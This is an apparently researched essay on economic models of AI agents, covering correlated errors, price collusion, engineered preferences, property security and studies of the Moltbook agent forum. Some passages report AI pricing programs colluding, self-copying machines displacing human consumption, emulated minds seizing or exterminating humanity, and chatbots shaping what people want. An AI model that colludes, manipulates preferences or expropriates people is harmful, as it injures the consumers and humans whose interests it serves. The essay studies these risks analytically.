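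He also argues that the market for such systems could not reach a stable equilibrium. A larger human population doesn't permanently lower wages, because the additional people also start businesses and find more work worth doing. In product markets, making more of something lowers its cost, as in Wright's law. If both are true of AI systems, extra copies would make the next one cheaper without making each copy less valuable, so owners would have no reason to stop building them.

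Critics reply that a market can clear every day while quantities keep growing. Trammell and Korinek's equation for an automated economy already allows such growth, and it treats machines as capital that can do labor's work. Byrnes's complaint about categories therefore mostly doesn't apply to the best formal models, but the complaint about force does, because the machines in those models never act against their owners.

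Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, makes the more general criticism that models of the economy after human-level AI usually leave out the same questions as models of today's economy, including who counts as an agent, where preferences come from and who enforces property rights. An economic model reduces the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations, so most of the hard thinking goes into choosing what to leave out. If a conclusion depends on ten such choices, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, all ten will be right only 0.6 percent of the time.

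That calculation is very sensitive to the 60 percent. If each choice has a 95 percent chance of being right, all ten will be right 60 percent of the time. The calculation also assumes that the choices are independent and that one mistake would overturn the conclusion. One reader asked Kulveit for clear cases where this happens, pointing out that forecasts of explosive growth or a falling labor share don't seem to depend on whether AI systems are consumers.

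I think that reply is right about growth but not about who benefits from it.

Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some machines copy themselves too readily, and nobody can perfectly tell them apart from the rest. The self-copying machines spread until the whole economy consists of machines making machines and human consumption falls to zero, though the problem might not show up in total output.

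### Counting the agents

Models of competition assume that someone can count the buyers and sellers, which is difficult when many of them use copies of the same AI model. If 100 firms set their prices this way, the market nominally has 100 sellers, but they may all make the same mistakes.

Economists often rely on individual mistakes canceling out. Hadfield and Koh note that errors by AI shopping agents leave prices undistorted if each buyer is small and the errors average zero and are independent of each other. For n agents whose errors have a correlation of r with one another,

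error of the average = individual error × √(r + (1 − r) / n)

Suppose 10,000 agents each misjudge a product's value by about $10. If their errors are independent, their average estimate is off by about 10 cents. With a correlation of 0.25, it is off by about $5, and adding more agents barely helps. People's errors are correlated too, as stock market bubbles show, but people usually differ from one another more than copies of the same AI model do. Hadfield and Koh think automated trading probably worsened the Flash Crash of 2010, which wiped about $1 trillion off share values in 15 minutes.

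Copies might also cooperate where theory predicts that people would not. Suppose two firms each earn $3 million if both keep prices high and $1 million if both cut them. A firm that cuts alone earns $5 million and leaves its rival with nothing. If they set prices only once, each firm earns more by cutting, whatever the other does, so theory predicts that both will cut and earn $1 million.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how programs that can read each other's code could avoid this. Each firm submits a program that keeps prices high if the rival's code is identical to its own and cuts them otherwise. A firm that submits anything else earns at most $1 million, so neither firm has a reason to switch.

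Pricing programs can keep prices high without seeing each other's code. Hadfield and Koh cite simulations in which independent programs learned to do this, and evidence of the same effect after German gas stations began using pricing software in 2017. If AI sellers generally behave this way, the price of machine labor could stay well above its running cost even with many sellers.

The law could make agents easier to count. Even human identity is partly a legal creation. China's Qin state imposed surnames in the 4th century BCE so it could tax and conscript people. Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments could register each AI agent to an accountable person or company, or give agents a legal identity and assets that a court could seize. Either rule would establish who the parties to a contract are, but neither would make copies of the same model make decisions independently.

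### Preferences that somebody else chose

Economists usually take preferences as given and study how people act on them. But developers try to choose an AI agent's preferences, and the agent's owner can give it new instructions overnight.

Experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether language models have stable preferences. Hadfield and Koh cite several in which models made choices much like those of the consumers in economics textbooks, and another that cast doubt on whether models' preferences are stable or easy to steer. The models had learned from economics textbooks, which may explain some of this behavior. The experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

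Owners may also choose an agent's preferences strategically. If two agents are dividing $100, an owner can do well against a flexible opponent by telling its agent to refuse anything below $60. But if both owners do this, there is no deal and the $100 is lost. People already hire stubborn lawyers for the same reason, but a lawyer who is paid only if there is a deal will probably give in eventually.

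AI could also change what people want. Kulveit compares future adults to five-year-olds, whose parents can change their wishes by explaining consequences, offering new experiences or applying pressure. The Australian Treasury's public lecture *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (2026) gives a milder example. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to buy sneakers or have a night out with friends may form the preference during the conversation. Economists normally infer from a purchase that the buyer is better off, but that inference is weaker if an AI system helped create the wish.

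Advertisers have influenced what people want for more than a century, and demand has remained fairly predictable. Budgets still limit what people can buy, and people can only eat so much, however persuasive a chatbot is. Changing preferences are therefore a bigger problem for judging whether people are better off than for predicting most of what they buy. The exceptions are forecasts that depend on a particular taste. For example, how much people will pay for human musicians could be hard to predict, because companies selling machine-made music would have a strong incentive to change that taste.

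### Who keeps their property when power shifts

Many optimistic forecasts expect people to live on investments after wages fall, which requires that they keep what they own. Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that they would keep it in a world of ems, which are computer emulations of human brains. Humans would start the em era owning everything, and ems would rely on the same courts and financial markets to protect their own property. Ems would also have personal ties to humans. Hanson thinks we leave retirees' savings alone today for similar reasons.

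Caplan answers that ems would live through millennia in a single human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance over a human year would be about 40 percent, which implies about 100 generations. At Hanson's typical em speed of a thousand times human, with 25 years to a generation, there would be 40 generations and an 18 percent chance. Even so, a risk of 0.5 percent per generation would be remarkably low by human standards, equivalent to one expropriation every 5,000 years.

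Hanson says that Caplan found the passage more reassuring than Hanson had intended, and that he can say little about what would happen after the em era, which might last a year or two. In a comment on Econlib (2016) after a debate with Caplan, Hanson clarified that he had meant the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year was no more than 30 percent. Caplan's own view is more comforting, since he expects people to copy only docile workers, who wouldn't seize anything.

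Owners have often lost their property when power shifted. Twenty years after the Norman Conquest of 1066, English landholders held about 5 percent of the land in England south of the River Tees. The United States took land from Native Americans by legal means as well as by war. After an 1887 law divided reservations into private plots and opened the rest to settlers, Native landholdings fell from 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. The settlers' titles remained secure throughout. This is a serious problem for Hanson's argument about shared courts, because a legal system can protect one group's property while taking another's.

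Japan's samurai are a closer parallel to workers replaced by machines. Conscripts took over their military role in the 1870s, and in 1876 the government converted the samurai's hereditary stipends into bonds. Great lords received enough to remain rich, but many ordinary samurai could not live on the interest, and inflation soon reduced its value. Some rebelled in 1877 and lost to the new conscript army.

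Owners who still had political power did better. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament paid slave owners £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending. The people they had enslaved received nothing. American slave owners, who had just lost a war, got no compensation in 1865.

Families have sometimes recovered after losing their property. Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson found that the sons of wealthy American slaveholders had largely caught up by 1900 with the sons of men who had lost less. In China, Alberto Alesina and colleagues found that the grandchildren of the pre-Communist elite earned about 16 percent more than other people, even though the revolution had taken their families' land. These families seem to have recovered through education, connections and attitudes to work. If machines do most jobs better than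 people, families may no longer be able to recover this way.

Any forecast in which people live on capital income therefore applies only if their property stays secure. History suggests that this is most likely if people keep real political power, or at least settle the terms before they lose it.

### Human-like patterns on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provides the largest public record of how they behave together. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities. Most agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that their owners install. At regular intervals, an agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps writing a comment or post.

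De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analyze 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 agents up to October 6, 2026. They compare the exponents of several patterns with earlier results for people.

| Pattern | Moltbook | Human sites |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per post, tail exponent | 2.22 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Subscribers per community, tail exponent | 2.40 | 1.86 |
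| Decay in the growth of comments as a post ages | −1.23 | about −1 |
| Direct replies as discussions grow | 1.03 | about 1 |
| Upvotes as discussions grow | 0.79 | about 1 |

The first two rows describe heavy tails: most posts or communities get little attention and a few get an enormous amount. Very large discussions are somewhat rarer on Moltbook. At Moltbook's exponent, discussions with more than 200 comments are about 43 percent as common as those with more than 100, compared with about 57 percent at an exponent of 1.8. A pure power law fitted the comments well at launch, but a lognormal distribution fits better over the whole period.

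Attention also fades in a similar way to attention on Twitter, with the percentage growth rate of a post's comments roughly inversely proportional to the post's age. Under the fitted exponent, growth is about 17 times slower after ten hours than after one, compared with ten times slower under the simple human rule of exact inverse proportion.

The clearest difference between AI agents and people is in upvotes. When a discussion among AI agents has ten times as many comments, it gets only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. De Marzo and colleagues don't know what causes this result, which held when they accounted for downvotes, authors' reputations, the age of posts and contentious subjects.

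The similarities are weaker evidence than they look, because different causes can produce the same pattern. On both Moltbook and Reddit, discussions that are deep for their size tend to be narrow. A branching process in which each comment attracts one reply on average also produces this pattern. Under that process, a discussion twice as large would be about 41 percent deeper and wider. On Moltbook, a discussion twice as large is only about 7 percent deeper but more than twice as wide, because agents mostly reply to the original post.

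Heavy tails don't require human-like minds either. Simple models in which each agent copies what it sees reproduce the heavy tails found in another population of AI agents (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026, *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*).

### Few returned contacts and no lasting leaders

Relationships between agents look much less human. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) studied Moltbook's first 40 days and found that 3.3 percent of interactions were reciprocated, compared with 22 to 60 percent on human platforms. More than 91 percent of post authors never returned to a discussion they had started. On Reddit, authors take part in roughly 30 to 40 percent of their own discussions.

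Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, also found little reciprocity. In their data from February 2, the top tenth of agents received nearly half of all interactions. The number of links between agents was about the number expected in a human network of that size. Hou and Ji conclude that Moltbook's interactions grow with its size as they do among people, but a single snapshot can't show how a network grows.

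Attention was unequal, but Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that the most influential agents changed from day to day. When they asked on the site which agents were influential, the replies didn't agree. However, their paper appeared about three weeks after Moltbook opened, which left very little time for lasting leaders to emerge.

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents learn from votes. They compared each agent's highest-rated and lowest-rated posts with the ones it wrote next. The new posts were no closer to the highest-rated ones than expected by chance. Commenting on another agent's post didn't make an agent's later writing more similar to that post either. But *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research that found agents shifting toward the kinds of content that get upvotes, so whether agents learn from votes is still an open question.

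### Operators, training text and instructions

It is often unclear who is acting on Moltbook. About 17,000 people controlled its 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, according to the security firm Wiz. Most of those agents never posted, but there could still be far fewer independent decision-makers than active agents.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to separate autonomous agents from those that people were prompting. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, so Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent had a ratio below 0.5, which suggests a timer, and 54.8 percent had a ratio above 1, which suggests human involvement.

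A 44-hour shutdown provided a check on the method, because owners had to reconnect their agents afterward. Agents with irregular timing made up 88 percent of those that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown. That supports the method, but timing could also be irregular because an owner turns off their laptop at night. Li found no link between timing and promotional content, though one might expect a link if people were behind the irregular accounts.

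De Marzo and colleagues think there is too much activity for people to plausibly control most interactions directly. They are probably right, but a person can shape thousands of comments with one instruction. Human prompting doesn't seem to explain the lack of reciprocity, though, because even among the agents Li classified as autonomous, reciprocity was 23 times lower than in human social networks.

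Training is another reason to discount the similarities. Language models learn from human writing, including online discussions, so they may reproduce the patterns of human forums without the motives that created them. Agents trained mainly by trial and error to make money might not reproduce those patterns. The differences from human behavior are more informative in this respect, since simple imitation would not produce them.

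But some of the differences may come from the site's design. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes in archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files. New limits on posting affected behavior immediately, while advice such as upvoting good posts had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. One redesign in March halved daily posts. Patterns that can change when someone edits a file have very little autonomy in Haavelmo's sense.

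The weak growth of upvotes could have the same cause, since the tests by De Marzo and colleagues didn't cover the instructions. But the exponent stayed between about 0.76 and 0.87 in every part of the data they examined, despite changes to the site.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a real society of agents would need members with their own objectives and the freedom to pursue them, and that Moltbook offers only limited evidence of either. For economic forecasts, the lack of stakes matters even more. Apart from some cryptocurrency promotion, agents on Moltbook have nothing to gain from posting or to lose from being ignored. The site therefore has little of the scarcity and competition that Hanson's argument depends on. Kagel and Battalio's rats, which had a budget and faced prices, provide a more direct test of it.
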